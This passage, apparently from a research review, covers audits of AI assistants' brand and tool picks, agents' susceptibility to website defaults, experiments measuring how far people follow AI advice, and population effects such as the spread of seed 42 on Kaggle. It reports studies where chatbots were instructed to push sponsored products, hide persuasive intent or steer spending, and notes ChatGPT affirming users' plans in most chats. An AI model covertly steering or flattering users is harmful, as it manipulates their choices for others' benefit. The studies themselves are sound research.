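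These figures give the share of answers that include each brand, not how often the assistant picks it over the others. Five brands could each appear in 90 percent of answers, so a high figure doesn't mean that one brand dominates. To calculate an effective number of options, an auditor would have to record which recommendation came first or divide each answer's weight among its five recommendations.

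Rienecker and colleagues also compared regions by taking the logarithm of the ratio of American to European recommendations and averaging it over the types of consumer. For weekend getaways, Gemini's average was 3.86, which means American cities appeared about 47 times as often as European ones. GPT-4o's was 1.71, or 5.5 times as often. DeepSeek's was −1.00, so European cities appeared 2.7 times as often as American ones.

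The tests ran in Sweden, but in English, which may have led the models to answer as if the user were American. Repeating them in Swedish, or with a stated location, would show how much of the gap comes from that. Rienecker and colleagues compare the getaway results with the world's most visited cities, but people usually take weekend trips close to home, so international tourism is a poor standard. The researchers also left out cities that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of answers, which would exaggerate the gap if a model spread its European suggestions over many cities.

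### Tracing a pick to its source

Knowing an assistant's usual pick isn't enough to tell where that pick came from. An auditor can narrow down the possible sources by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible source | How it could affect the pick | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in training data | The model learned from many examples that use the option | Compare models trained on different data |
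| Later training | The company trained the model further toward answers it preferred | Compare the model before and after this training, where both versions are available |
| System instructions | The company's standing instructions, or the software around the model, favor an option | Run the same model with and without them |
| Retrieved pages | The assistant searches the web and follows what it finds | Turn off search, or substitute other pages |
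| A website's defaults | The site has already selected or promoted an option | Change the selected option and nothing else |

Training data is the hardest source to test because companies rarely disclose it. Ong and Vikati found that, among tools that connect JavaScript programs to databases, Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma, from 2019, 79 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 4.6 always picked Drizzle, from 2022. They suggested that more recent training data explained the shift, but Amplifying's later report gives both models the same training cutoff, August 2025. The mix of data may still have differed, but later stages of training are at least as plausible an explanation.

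Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also have the same training cutoff, January 2026. On 248 prompts, they made the same choice between writing custom code and using an existing product 95 percent of the time, but they chose the same tool only 80 percent of the time. Amplifying concludes that the tendency to build is a trait of the model generation and that brand preferences are less fixed. Because the comparison covers only two models, both from one company, it can't separate the effect of shared training data from that of shared later training.

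The software around a model is easier to inspect, at least after a leak. Claude Code's source code became public in March 2026, and Ong and Vikati report in *Claude Code's Leak* that they found more than 120 companies named in it. A longer version, *Every Vendor and Tool We Found Hardcoded in Claude Code*, counts 89 documentation sites among those preapproved for fetching web pages. Easier access to a vendor's documentation could favor its product, but the presence of a name in the code does not show that it affects what the assistant picks.

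Retrieved web pages may explain some of the differences between agents. Several of the Codex answers that Ong reproduces end with a list of web sources, and the one recommending Statsig lists Statsig's own documentation and pricing pages first. Claude Code's answers to the same prompts list no sources. Running Codex again without web access would show whether the pages changed its picks.

An agent's explanation can suggest another test. In one project, Fable 5 wrote its own login system instead of using Supabase, explaining that Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create". If that was the real obstacle, supplying the keys in advance should change its choice.

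### When agents accept a website's defaults

When an assistant shops on a website, it encounters defaults that someone else has set. If it accepts them, those defaults become its choices, and also the user's unless the user steps in.

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,600 agents, running on six models, shopped in a simulated online grocery store. Each agent chose one product from each of six categories. When the store had preselected a product, agents chose it more often than agents in a control group did. Setting reasoning to high weakened this effect, mainly in each company's flagship model, but made agents more responsive to cues about what other people choose, mainly in the smaller models.

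To find out whether agents follow defaults more than people do, researchers have to give both the same task. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) adapted a game in which players choose between baskets of hidden prizes and spend points to see what is inside. In half the games, the player could accept a default, the basket with the most prizes. The table shows average points earned. Choosing at random would earn 150 points and perfect play about 184.

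| Player | Without a default | With a default | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 160.9 | 174.9 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 179.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 143.0 | 179.5 | 36.6 |

GPT-4o Mini gained the most, partly because it played so badly on its own, paying to uncover far more than it needed. GPT-4o gained only slightly more than people did. With a default, four models, including these two, averaged exactly 179.54 points, as they would if they had accepted the default every time. That was a good policy in this game because the default was usually a good basket, but it would be a bad one on a website whose defaults serve the seller.

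A later paper on the same kind of task, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026), reports that models were far more responsive than people to defaults and suggestions, which sometimes helped them and sometimes hurt them. Some newer reasoning models came close to human levels, but they did so inconsistently and used much more computation.

A page can also influence an agent without preselecting anything. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), Cherep, Ma and colleagues had agents choose between two products in an online shop and added one sentence below a product's name, stating that it was a best seller or an expert's top pick, that shipping was free, or that the sale was final. These additions shifted people's choices by an average of 9.9 percentage points. Across 17 models, the shift ranged from −4.0 to 37.2 points and exceeded the human average for eight of them.

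The added sentence usually mattered more when the products were otherwise alike. With GPT-5, the effect was 13.4 points for ordinary pairs and 53.3 points for pairs with the same price and rating. Cherep and colleagues did not test people on the matched pairs, so there is no human result to compare with the larger figure. Still, it suggests that a seller could win many close decisions by adding a line of text, especially when the user has given the agent no preference.

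### How an audit goes wrong

Extracting the recommended tool from each answer is a common source of error, particularly when a model grades its own answers. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of Claude Code's extractions by hand and found about 85 percent accurate, but their published intervals don't account for this error. Even the example in their methods section is doubtful, because the answer to a prompt for a database recommends PostgreSQL, used through Drizzle, but the recorded pick is Drizzle, which belongs to a different category. For the Codex comparison, Ong started with automatic pattern matching, which was about 90 percent accurate in a spot check. A full manual review then changed 224 of 1,470 results, or 15 percent. An auditor should have people label a sample in every category, because the error rate can be modest overall but large in a single category.

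Some picks show that the agent noticed which tools the project already uses, but not that it prefers them. Claude Code, for example, chose FastAPI for every programming interface in the Python project, which was already built with FastAPI. The auditor can drop categories that the project has already settled, or repeat the request in an empty folder.

Earlier sessions can also affect later ones. Amplifying had to collect its Fable 5 results for the Python project again after what it calls a contamination issue.

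Finally, an update can make an audit obsolete, and combined figures can hide the change. For ready-made interface components, Amplifying lists shadcn/ui as the top pick in both February and June, though its share fell from 90 to 52 percent. In the browser-based project, all three February models had favored shadcn/ui, but Fable 5 picked a rival, Mantine, all ten times. Auditors should therefore report the date and the exact versions of the model and the software around it, and repeat the audit in each context when either changes.

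## Measuring how far people follow a suggestion

An audit shows what an assistant recommends, but not whether the recommendation changes anyone's choice. Counting the people who end up with the suggested option overstates the assistant's influence, because some of them would have chosen it without the suggestion.

### Why acceptance rates mislead

Suppose 90 percent of developers keep PostgreSQL when an agent suggests it. If 80 percent would have picked it anyway, the suggestion changed the choice of only 10 percent of developers. If 30 percent keep an obscure database that only 1 percent would have picked on their own, the suggestion changed the choice of 29 percent, so the agent had more influence despite the lower acceptance rate.

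Surveys that ask whether people have ever followed a recommendation also don't show how often they follow one. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) cites a July 2026 survey in which 57.5 percent of US adults who use AI at least occasionally said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. If someone follows each recommendation with probability *q* and receives *m* of them, the chance of following at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*. With ten recommendations and an 8 percent probability of following each, that chance is 57 percent.

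Chat logs rarely record what the user decided. Tannenbaum, who works for Aiso, a company that helps brands become more visible in AI answers, examined 67 conversations about a purchase, most of them about hotels and travel. The assistant offered options or places to buy in 52 of them. The user wrote again about the same purchase in only 18, and nobody reported buying anything or giving up on the purchase.

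Retailers' records show the visit but not the conversation before it. *Straight to the Product* (2026) matches people's conversations with assistants to their browsing at 20 large retailers. People went to the products the assistant had named, but 89 percent of store visits after a recommendation showed no link from the assistant. Most of those visits followed a web search, so the store would credit the search engine.

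Linking the two records still doesn't show that the conversation caused the visit. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026), who work for the vendor Scrunch AI, point out that assistants often mention brands that people already use, and whose sites they would have visited anyway. The researchers therefore looked only at users with no recent contact with the recommended brand and compared them with matched placebos. Searches for the brand rose by 4.3 percentage points and visits to its site by 2.4. This is a better estimate than a raw count, but matching can only adjust for differences the researchers can see. It can't rule out that someone who asks about running watches was already about to search for them.

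### Randomizing the recommendation

A more reliable method is to decide at random which recommendation each person receives. The groups would then have made similar choices, on average, without any advice, so a difference between their final choices must come from the difference in what the assistant recommended. Pass-through is the fraction of the difference between two recommendations that appears in people's final choices:

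pass-through = (mean final choice with A − mean final choice with B) / (recommendation A − recommendation B)

Suppose an assistant advises one group to save $400 a month and another to save $200, and the groups decide on averages of $310 and $260. Pass-through is (310 − 260) / (400 − 200), or 0.25. It would be 0 if people ignored the advice and 1 if the averages differed by the full $200. A value of 0.25 could mean that everyone moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, or that a quarter of people adopted it exactly and the rest ignored it, so researchers should also look at individual choices.

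The formula also works for a choice between two products if A counts as 1 and B as 0. If 70 percent choose A when the assistant recommends it and 50 percent choose A when it recommends B, pass-through is 0.20. The acceptance rate in the same data is 70 percent in the first group and 50 percent in the second, or 60 percent on average. That average would still be 50 percent if everyone ignored the advice, because a random recommendation would match a person's own choice half the time.

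Pass-through shows how much it matters which option an assistant recommends. Measuring the effect of getting any advice requires another group that gets none.

### The Korean pension experiment

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured pass-through among 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 who had workplace pensions and chose their own investments. Participants divided a hypothetical balance among 11 products, using a table of past returns and risk. They then saw a portfolio an AI system had built from the same table, and entered a final allocation. They could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won, depending on how their portfolio did in a simulation.

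The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two AI portfolios. The aggressive one, from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, put 30 percent in a very risky product, while the conservative one, from GPT-4o, put 5 percent in the same product. Participants did not know which model had produced their portfolio. Half of them also saw a short paragraph explaining the portfolio.

A portfolio is a list of 11 percentages, so the simple formula doesn't apply directly. Choi, Kim and colleagues instead calculated where each portfolio *p* fell on a line between the conservative recommendation *C* and the aggressive recommendation *A*:

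*a*(*p*) = (*A* − *C*) · (*p* − *C*) / ‖*A* − *C*‖²

The dot means multiplying matching entries in the two lists and adding the results. The denominator is the sum of the squared differences between the recommendations. The conservative portfolio scores 0, the aggressive one scores 1, and a portfolio halfway between them scores 0.5. Pass-through is the difference in average score between the two groups, adjusted for participants' initial portfolios.

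The estimate was 0.37 (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43). For example, the aggressive portfolio had 20 percentage points more in very risky products than the conservative one, and participants who saw the aggressive portfolio ended up with 8 points more in those products than participants who saw the conservative one. Their portfolios also had higher expected returns and more volatility, but no detectable difference in return per unit of risk.

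After seeing the advice, 81 percent of participants revised their portfolios. Of those, 95 percent moved toward the recommendation, and on average they made about half of the suggested change. On a measure of distance, participants moved 0.11 closer to the portfolio they had seen and about 0.03 closer to the one they had not. From most people's starting points, the two portfolios lay in broadly similar directions. If everyone had seen the same portfolio, the researchers could not have told how much of the movement depended on the specific recommendation.

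The explanation had no detectable effect. Pass-through was 0.41 with it and 0.32 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.18). But the published standard errors imply a 95 percent interval for the difference of about −0.04 to 0.22, so the experiment doesn't rule out a large effect.

Some participants may have resisted the advice because they overrated their own portfolios. When asked afterward, 27 percent believed their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, which was true of only 3 percent. People who wrongly believed this moved 14 percent of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26 percent for everyone else. But they may have come to believe it only after rejecting the advice.

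The advice dates from spring 2024, and people may respond differently to the more capable models available now. The procedure could also have lowered pass-through compared with an open request, because participants had already committed to a portfolio of their own and had to type in the AI's numbers to adopt its portfolio instead. The experiment therefore tested a named recommendation, which is the weakest form of advice default.

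### Books placed first and books argued for

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how much influence comes from an option's position and how much from what the assistant says about it. In two experiments, 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a Kindle book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five recent models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

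| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book (95% interval) | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% (18.3–26.5%) | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% (22.5–31.2%) | 3.6% |
| First, and the chatbot argued for them | 61.2% (56.4–65.9%) | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% (50.6–60.4%) | 35.1% |
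| The chatbot argued for them but hid its intent | 40.7% (35.9–45.5%) | 9.5% |

Putting the sponsored books first in the chat raised their share of choices by about 7 points over chance, which was not significantly different from their share on the search page. When the chatbot also argued for them, their share rose by another 34 points. That is about half the way from chance to everyone choosing a sponsored book.

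In this setting, order mattered much less than what the chatbot said. But the first book in the list users could swipe through wasn't a default, because nobody received it by doing nothing and the chatbot did not present it as its pick. The experiments also didn't test a bare recommendation, such as "I'd choose this one", so they can't show how much of the increase came from the endorsement and how much from the arguments that went with it.

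The share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with labels and a warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The standard errors are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase, so disclosure may have helped somewhat. Even with disclosure, more than half chose a sponsored book.

Most participants did not care much about their choice. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, only 30 to 39 percent of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. In the groups where the chatbot had argued for sponsored books, about 5 percent of participants switched to the dollar after learning which books were sponsored. Persuading someone to buy an expensive product may be harder.

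A chatbot can also change people's choices by telling them something useful, such as that a book resembles one they loved. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, made this explanation less plausible by having people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. The share of people who chose the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when the chatbot promoted it and fell by almost 30 when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The share therefore differed by roughly 50 points between the two recommendations, a pass-through of about 0.5. Accurate information could explain the increase but not the decrease. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers said it belonged to a bank and disclosed the bank's interest, and it influenced people more than human advisers who had a financial incentive to persuade.

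### Advice shown and advice on request

People can follow advice only if they see it. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a trial by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a British government unit, with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. One group had no AI help, one could click to ask a chatbot, and one could not answer without the chatbot's involvement. According to BIT's summary, this last group saw advice by default, but according to its methods section, they had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering each question.

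Each scenario contained a detail that often biases people's decisions. In one, participants had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned of a better room that was free. Half had already paid $300 for the hotel room, and half had paid $30. The money was spent whichever room they chose, but without AI help, the share who kept the hotel room was 29 percentage points higher among those who had paid more. The table, calculated from BIT's regressions, shows how strongly the detail affected choices in three scenarios.

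| Scenario | No AI | On request | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the hotel room after paying more for it | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points |
| Abandoning the more reliable taxi route after one bad trip | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points |
| Rejecting a cheap subscription when a poor-value one appears beside a costlier one | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points |

Advice had a larger effect when participants had to consult the chatbot, but it did not always help. In the subscription scenario, it tripled the bias. This may be because the chatbot sometimes recognized the poor-value option as a decoy and then recommended the expensive subscription the decoy was there to promote, as it did in BIT's own tests.

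In another scenario, participants guessed how many babies are born in the US each day after seeing a random number, either 100 or 50,000. The median guesses in the two groups were about 24,000 apart without AI help, but only about 2,000 apart when participants saw the chatbot's advice. The chatbot could supply the correct figure, so the smaller gap probably reflects access to information more than a tendency to follow suggestions.

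A fourth group had a chatbot that asked questions instead of giving answers. This chatbot had no significant effect on any of the three biases that the ordinary chatbot reduced. No version had a significant effect on how participants later answered two similar questions without AI help.

Many people left the experiment rather than use the chatbot. Among attentive participants, 94 percent of those without AI finished, compared with 83 percent of those who could ask for it, 70 percent of those who had to use it and 65 percent of those who had the questioning version. Those who left differed from those who stayed, and BIT calculates that some of the results could shrink a lot or reverse under worst-case assumptions.

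Advice given on request also reaches different people than unprompted advice does. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, studied a trial of an algorithm that advised people on health insurance. They predicted whose choices the advice would have changed most, and those people were less likely to ask for it. An assistant that offers suggestions unprompted may therefore influence people whom a study of voluntary users would miss.

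### Spending with an assistant's help

*The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment on how shopping with an assistant affects spending. The 265 participants each received €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and kept whatever they didn't spend. They used ordinary search, ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products.

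People who used an assistant spent more than those who used search. The increase was largest with the steering version, at over €1 on average. Zac and Gal conclude that the assistants raised spending without improving quality, because the products had similar Amazon ratings in all four groups. But ratings are a crude measure of quality and may not reflect whether a shirt fits well or lasts. Each group also had about 66 people, so the estimates of the size of the effects are not very precise.

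Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending partly to positive wording and partly to the assistants' tendency to recommend established brands, whereas Amazon's search tends to promote best sellers. They randomized which tool people used, not which product it recommended, so their result combines these influences with every other difference between chatting and searching. It measures how using an assistant changed spending in this setting, but it can't be converted into a pass-through.

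### Evidence that people don't follow

In a donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, AI advice made no detectable difference to how much people gave. Participants gave a malaria charity an average of £25.80 of a possible £97 lottery prize after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice.

The AI and human advisers suggested almost the same amounts on average, so these figures don't show that people ignored the advice. ChatGPT suggested an amount in 64 percent of conversations, and those suggestions averaged £36.70. Human advisers who named an amount suggested an average of £35.90. Even if everyone had followed a suggestion exactly, average donations in the two groups would have differed by less than a pound.

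ChatGPT also adapted to the person it was advising. When the researchers put the donation decision to it directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation with users, it suggested much less. It explicitly or implicitly affirmed the user's plans in 87 percent of chats, compared with 47 percent for human advisers, and an adviser who mostly agrees with people gives them little reason to change their minds. The comparison with the group that had no advice is also fairly imprecise, since the published intervals are compatible with AI advice reducing donations by about £10 or raising them by about £1.

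According to the summary of a news report, *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026), consumers reject about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggest. This figure also seems to show weak influence, but it is weak evidence because the summary doesn't identify the research behind it or explain what counted as a rejection.

Even an accurate rejection rate would not show how much assistants influence shoppers. If an assistant lists five products and the shopper buys one, the shopper has rejected 80 percent of the suggestions but still bought something the assistant chose. And if shoppers accept four in ten suggested products that they would otherwise never have considered, the assistant influences them a great deal.

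### What could reconcile the results

The results probably differ partly because some of the advice departed further from what people already intended. Salvi and colleagues chose books at random and told the chatbot to argue for them. In the donation experiment, ChatGPT had no such instructions and tended to go along with the user. The book results are therefore better evidence of what a company could achieve by telling its assistant to sell than of what assistants do by default.

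People also cared more about some choices than others. Two-thirds of the book buyers preferred a dollar to their book, but people often have settled views about giving to charity. This fits the older research, in which defaults had less effect on environmental choices than on consumer purchases.

How far people follow advice may also depend on whether they have already made a choice. Participants in the pension experiment entered a full portfolio before seeing the advice. In the donation experiment, those who received advice first stated an initial amount, which strongly predicted their final one. The book buyers did not choose beforehand, and a user who leaves a choice open is probably more like them.

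Trust doesn't explain the pattern well. Participants in the donation experiment trusted ChatGPT more than human advisers, yet their donations were no different. Shoppers in Zac and Gal's study reported less trust in the assistants than in ordinary search but spent more when they used the assistants. Asking people how much they trust an assistant is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they choose.

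Repeating the donation experiment with randomized advice would help separate these explanations. ChatGPT could recommend £20 to some participants and £80 to others. If pass-through were close to zero, settled views about charity would likely explain the original result. If it were near the 0.37 in the pension experiment, it would be more likely that ChatGPT had originally given people little reason to change their plans.

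### Separating default pull, information and persuasion

An assistant's suggestion can influence a choice because it is already in place, because it comes as a recommendation, because it conveys useful facts, or because the assistant argues well. A test can separate these by varying them one at a time. Suppose participants choose between two travel insurance policies, each better in some respects. For every participant, the researchers randomly select one policy to favor, and then present it in one of these ways:

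| Version | What the participant sees | What pass-through measures |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected | One policy already ticked, with a note that a random draw picked it | Default pull without endorsement |
| Named | The assistant recommends one policy without ticking it or giving reasons | Endorsement |
| Facts | True facts that favor one policy, with no recommendation | Information |
| Named with facts | The recommendation and the same facts | Endorsement and information together |
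| Argued | The same recommendation and facts, but the assistant makes a case for the policy | The previous version plus persuasion |
| Filled in | The assistant recommends one policy and has already ticked it | Endorsement and default pull together |

Subtracting one pass-through from another gives the effect of the added element. For example, "argued" minus "named with facts" measures persuasion, and "filled in" minus "named" measures how much a ticked box adds to a recommendation. The combined effect of two elements may differ from the sum of their separate effects. A ticked box might have little effect on its own but a large one when people believe the assistant ticked it for a good reason. The researchers could check this by comparing "filled in" with the sum of "preselected" and "named".

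The researchers could better distinguish persuasion from information by adding a policy that is worse in every respect, as Greubel and colleagues did with their funds. They should also check the transcripts, since an assistant in the "argued" version might introduce new facts or drift toward what the user already prefers.

Asking people their preferences beforehand could make them stick to what they said, so the researchers could ask only a random half of participants and see whether pass-through differs between the halves. To avoid BIT's problem with dropouts, they should make every version take about the same time and try to record a choice from everyone who starts.

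To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a pass-through of 0.10 when opinion is evenly divided, a test of one version needs about 780 people, 390 for each of the two recommendations. Detecting a *difference* of 0.10 between two versions takes more than 3,100 people, about 780 per recommendation in each version. This is one reason the pension experiment, with 400 participants, could measure pass-through fairly precisely but not show whether the explanation changed it.

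## Measuring the effect on a whole population

Pass-through measures how strongly a recommendation affects the people who receive it. The recommendation's effect on a whole population also depends on how many people receive it and what they would have chosen otherwise.

### The share-shift formula

Suppose an assistant's pick rate for an option is *p*, and the option would have a share *b* of all choices if the assistant didn't exist. If a fraction *f* of choices follows the assistant and the rest stay as they were, the option's new share is (1 − *f*)*b* + *fp*. Subtracting *b* gives the change:

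change in share = *f*(*p* − *b*)

The fraction *f* is the share of people who use the assistant, times the share of those users who leave the choice open, times the share of that group who keep the assistant's pick.

For example, suppose 60 percent of developers use an assistant, half of them leave the choice of a CI/CD tool open, and 80 percent of those keep what it picks. Then *f* is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.24. If the assistant picks one tool 94 percent of the time, and half of developers would have used that tool anyway, the tool's share rises by 0.24 × (0.94 − 0.50), or about 10.6 percentage points. These inputs are invented, apart from the pick rate, which is close to the one for GitHub Actions in Ong and Vikati's audit. Even an assistant that nearly always picks the same tool may therefore move the whole market much less than its pick rate suggests.

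The table shows what happens to the 10.6-point rise when one input changes by 10 points.

| Input | Change | New rise in share |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people using the assistant | 0.60 to 0.70 | 12.3 points |
| Share of users leaving the choice open | 0.50 to 0.60 | 12.7 points |
| Share of those users keeping the pick | 0.80 to 0.90 | 11.9 points |
| Pick rate (*p*) | 0.94 to 0.84 | 8.2 points |
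| Share without the assistant (*b*) | 0.50 to 0.60 | 8.2 points |

The pick rate, *p*, and the share who would choose the option without the assistant, *b*, matter most in this example, and *b* is much harder to estimate. An audit can measure a pick rate to within a few points, but nobody can observe what people would have chosen without the assistant. The rise would be 17.8 points if *b* were 0.20 and 3.4 points if it were 0.80. If *b* were higher than *p*, the assistant would make the option less common. The share of users who leave the choice open is also poorly known, and varying it from 0.20 to 0.80 moves the result from 4.2 to 16.9 points.

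The raw acceptance rate overstates the share of people who follow the assistant, because some would have chosen the same tool anyway. If half of people would choose the tool anyway, an acceptance rate of 80 percent means that only 60 percent are following the assistant, and half of the remaining 40 percent chose the tool on their own (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). The rise in the example would then be 7.9 points.

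The formula also assumes that people who leave the choice open would otherwise have chosen as everyone else does, and that the assistant has no effect on people who don't use it. Neither assumption is certain, because beginners may leave more choices open, and a tool that spreads through an assistant will also reach people who don't use the assistant, through tutorials and colleagues' projects.

### Ways to estimate the shift from real data

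Researchers cannot observe *b*, so they have to estimate it from something they can, and each method relies on a different assumption.

| Design | What researchers compare | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted time series | The trend after the assistant arrives and the trend before | The old trend would have continued, and nothing else changed it at the same time |
| Comparison group | Changes among people or communities more and less exposed to the assistant | Both groups would have changed equally without it |
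| Outage | Choices while the assistant is down and at similar times when it is working | Outages are unrelated to other influences on the choice, and few people switch to a rival or wait |
| Model update | Choices before and after the assistant's pick changes | Nothing else changes the option's popularity at that moment |
| Randomized default | Users to whom the provider randomly gives different picks | One user's pick doesn't affect another user's choice |

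### The number 42 on Kaggle

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examines whether AI assistants have made people's code more alike. It uses 61,565 public Python submissions to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, from 2019 to mid-2026.

The paper begins with the random seed, a number that makes the random steps in a program come out the same way each time. Developers usually don't care which number they use, and many had long used 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. By May 2026, 91.9 percent of the submissions that set a seed used 42 at least once.

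To estimate how much the trend changed, Burtch fitted an interrupted time series:

*y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*Post*ₜ + β₃(*t* × *Post*ₜ) + εₜ

Here *y* is the share using 42, *t* is the number of months since ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, and *Post* is 1 after the release and 0 before it. The coefficient β₁ is the trend before the release, β₂ is any sudden jump at the release, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterward.

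The paper's text and its table of estimates give different values for the new trend. According to the text, the monthly increase "roughly tripled to 0.92 points" from 0.31. In the table, 0.918 is β₃, the *change* in the monthly increase, so the new rate is 0.315 + 0.918, or 1.23 points a month, about four times the old one. The data support the higher rate. Starting from the fitted 42.5 percent at the release, a rise of 1.23 points a month gives about 94 percent by mid-May 2026, while 0.92 points a month gives only 81 percent.

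If the old trend had continued, the share would have reached about 55 percent by then, so the estimated shift is roughly 36 points. The share did not jump significantly at the release, which is consistent with people taking up assistants gradually. A sample of machine-learning code on GitHub, a site where developers store and share projects, shows a similar change in trend.

### How much of the rise comes from assistants

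The timing suggests that assistants caused the increase, but other things also changed after 2022. For more direct evidence, Burtch trained a classifier to tell AI-written code comments from human ones, using submissions that predate ChatGPT and solutions to the same contests by four AI models. In contests left out of the training data, the classifier gave 1.7 percent of the human submissions a score above 0.5, compared with 87 to 96 percent of the AI ones.

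Among submissions that set a seed, those at the top of the classifier's scale were an estimated 12.5 percentage points more likely to use 42 than those at the bottom (95 percent confidence interval 5.0 to 19.9). The estimate adjusts for who wrote each submission and which competition it was for, so it doesn't simply reflect a difference between kinds of contestant.

The 12.5-point association is much smaller than the 36-point shift it is supposed to explain. It would account for only about a third of the shift even if every submission had moved from the bottom of the scale to the top, and by mid-2026 the classifier labeled only about 17 percent of submissions as containing AI-written comments. By the share-shift formula, assistants that always picked 42 would have had to determine the seed in about 82 percent of seeded submissions to produce the whole shift.

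Part of the gap may come from the classifier, whose results Burtch treats as a lower bound on AI use. It can't recognize an assistant's work if the contestant deletes or rewrites the comments, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Contestants may also have copied 42 from one another's published code, some of which assistants had written. But causes unrelated to AI could also have contributed to the rise, and these data don't show how much.

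### Code that looks alike but works differently

People can use the same seed and still solve a problem differently, so Burtch measured the similarity between submissions to the same contest using two numerical representations of the code. TF-IDF counts words and symbols and gives more weight to rare ones, so it captures how the code is written. The other representation comes from Voyage code-3, a model trained to find code that does similar things, so it captures the approach. Burtch left out comments and masked the seeds.

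To check that the Voyage and TF-IDF representations measured different things, the paper combined five modeling methods with five ways of naming variables. Programs with the same method but different names were 0.03 apart in Voyage and 0.75 apart in TF-IDF. Programs with different methods but the same names were 0.27 apart in Voyage and 0.10 apart in TF-IDF.

The study measured the average distance between submissions and their effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent ways a contest's submissions differ. The table shows how the monthly trend in each measure changed after ChatGPT's release.

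| Measure | How the code is written | The approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | −0.0017 (−0.0029 to −0.0005) | −0.0007 (−0.0021 to 0.0006) |
| Effective rank | −0.160 (−0.239 to −0.081) | 0.044 (−0.019 to 0.106) |

The writing became more alike on both measures, but approaches did not change significantly on either. The result for approaches is less conclusive on average distance, because the interval includes a decline larger than the one estimated for the writing. Effective rank is better evidence that approaches stayed varied, because its interval rules out a decline close to the one in the writing. However, approaches were slightly more similar by average distance in contests with more AI-written comments. This association was about half as large as the one for writing.

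Submissions from people who had competed before ChatGPT existed also became more similar in writing, by 0.032 in the first half of 2026, and barely changed in approach. New contestants who rely heavily on AI therefore don't explain the result.

Burtch argues that people's work becomes more alike in the parts they delegate. A contestant may tell an assistant which algorithm to use but say nothing about the seed, the variable names or how to load the data. The assistant fills in those details in much the same way for everyone, while the algorithms stay varied because people still choose them. Consistent with this account, variable names, library names and commands for loading and plotting data became more similar, but calls to machine-learning algorithms did not.

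The study did not observe what contestants asked their assistants, though, so they may have delegated more than this account supposes. Kaggle's leaderboards reward better methods but not more original variable names, so contestants have a reason to replace an assistant's usual algorithm and keep its other choices. In the formula, the delegation account concerns how many people leave a choice open, while this alternative concerns how many keep the assistant's pick. Researchers could use chat logs to distinguish the two. Either way, the result may not apply to routine programming. Burtch expects approaches to converge more when a developer cares that a bug is fixed but not how.

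### Drift that looks like an AI effect

In an interrupted time series, a change that was already under way can look like an effect of AI. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, received 986 new questions in September 2026. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that this is 99.1 percent below the site's 2022 level. But the monthly total had peaked at 207,000 in March 2014, more than eight years before ChatGPT, so assistants can't have caused the whole decline.

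A comparison group helps only if both groups would have followed the same trend without AI. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tested this assumption on Reddit. They compared 26 communities that give factual advice, on topics like law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities whose posts AI could less easily replace. They also looked at 29 support communities and six "curiosity" communities, where people ask questions for fun.

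They compared each community's posts from December 2021 to May 2022 with its posts from the same months a year later, after ChatGPT's release. Using the same months prevented seasonal swings from distorting the result. The estimated effect was the change in each group minus the change in the hobby communities.

They then repeated the calculation at 66 earlier dates, as if ChatGPT had been released on each one. The true effect at these placebo dates is zero, so an average estimate far from zero would indicate that the groups were already diverging before the release.

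| Communities | Estimate at ChatGPT's release | Average at placebo dates |
|---|---|---|
| Factual advice | +0.050 | −0.004 |
| Support | −0.018 | +0.104 |
| Curiosity | −0.202 | −0.197 |

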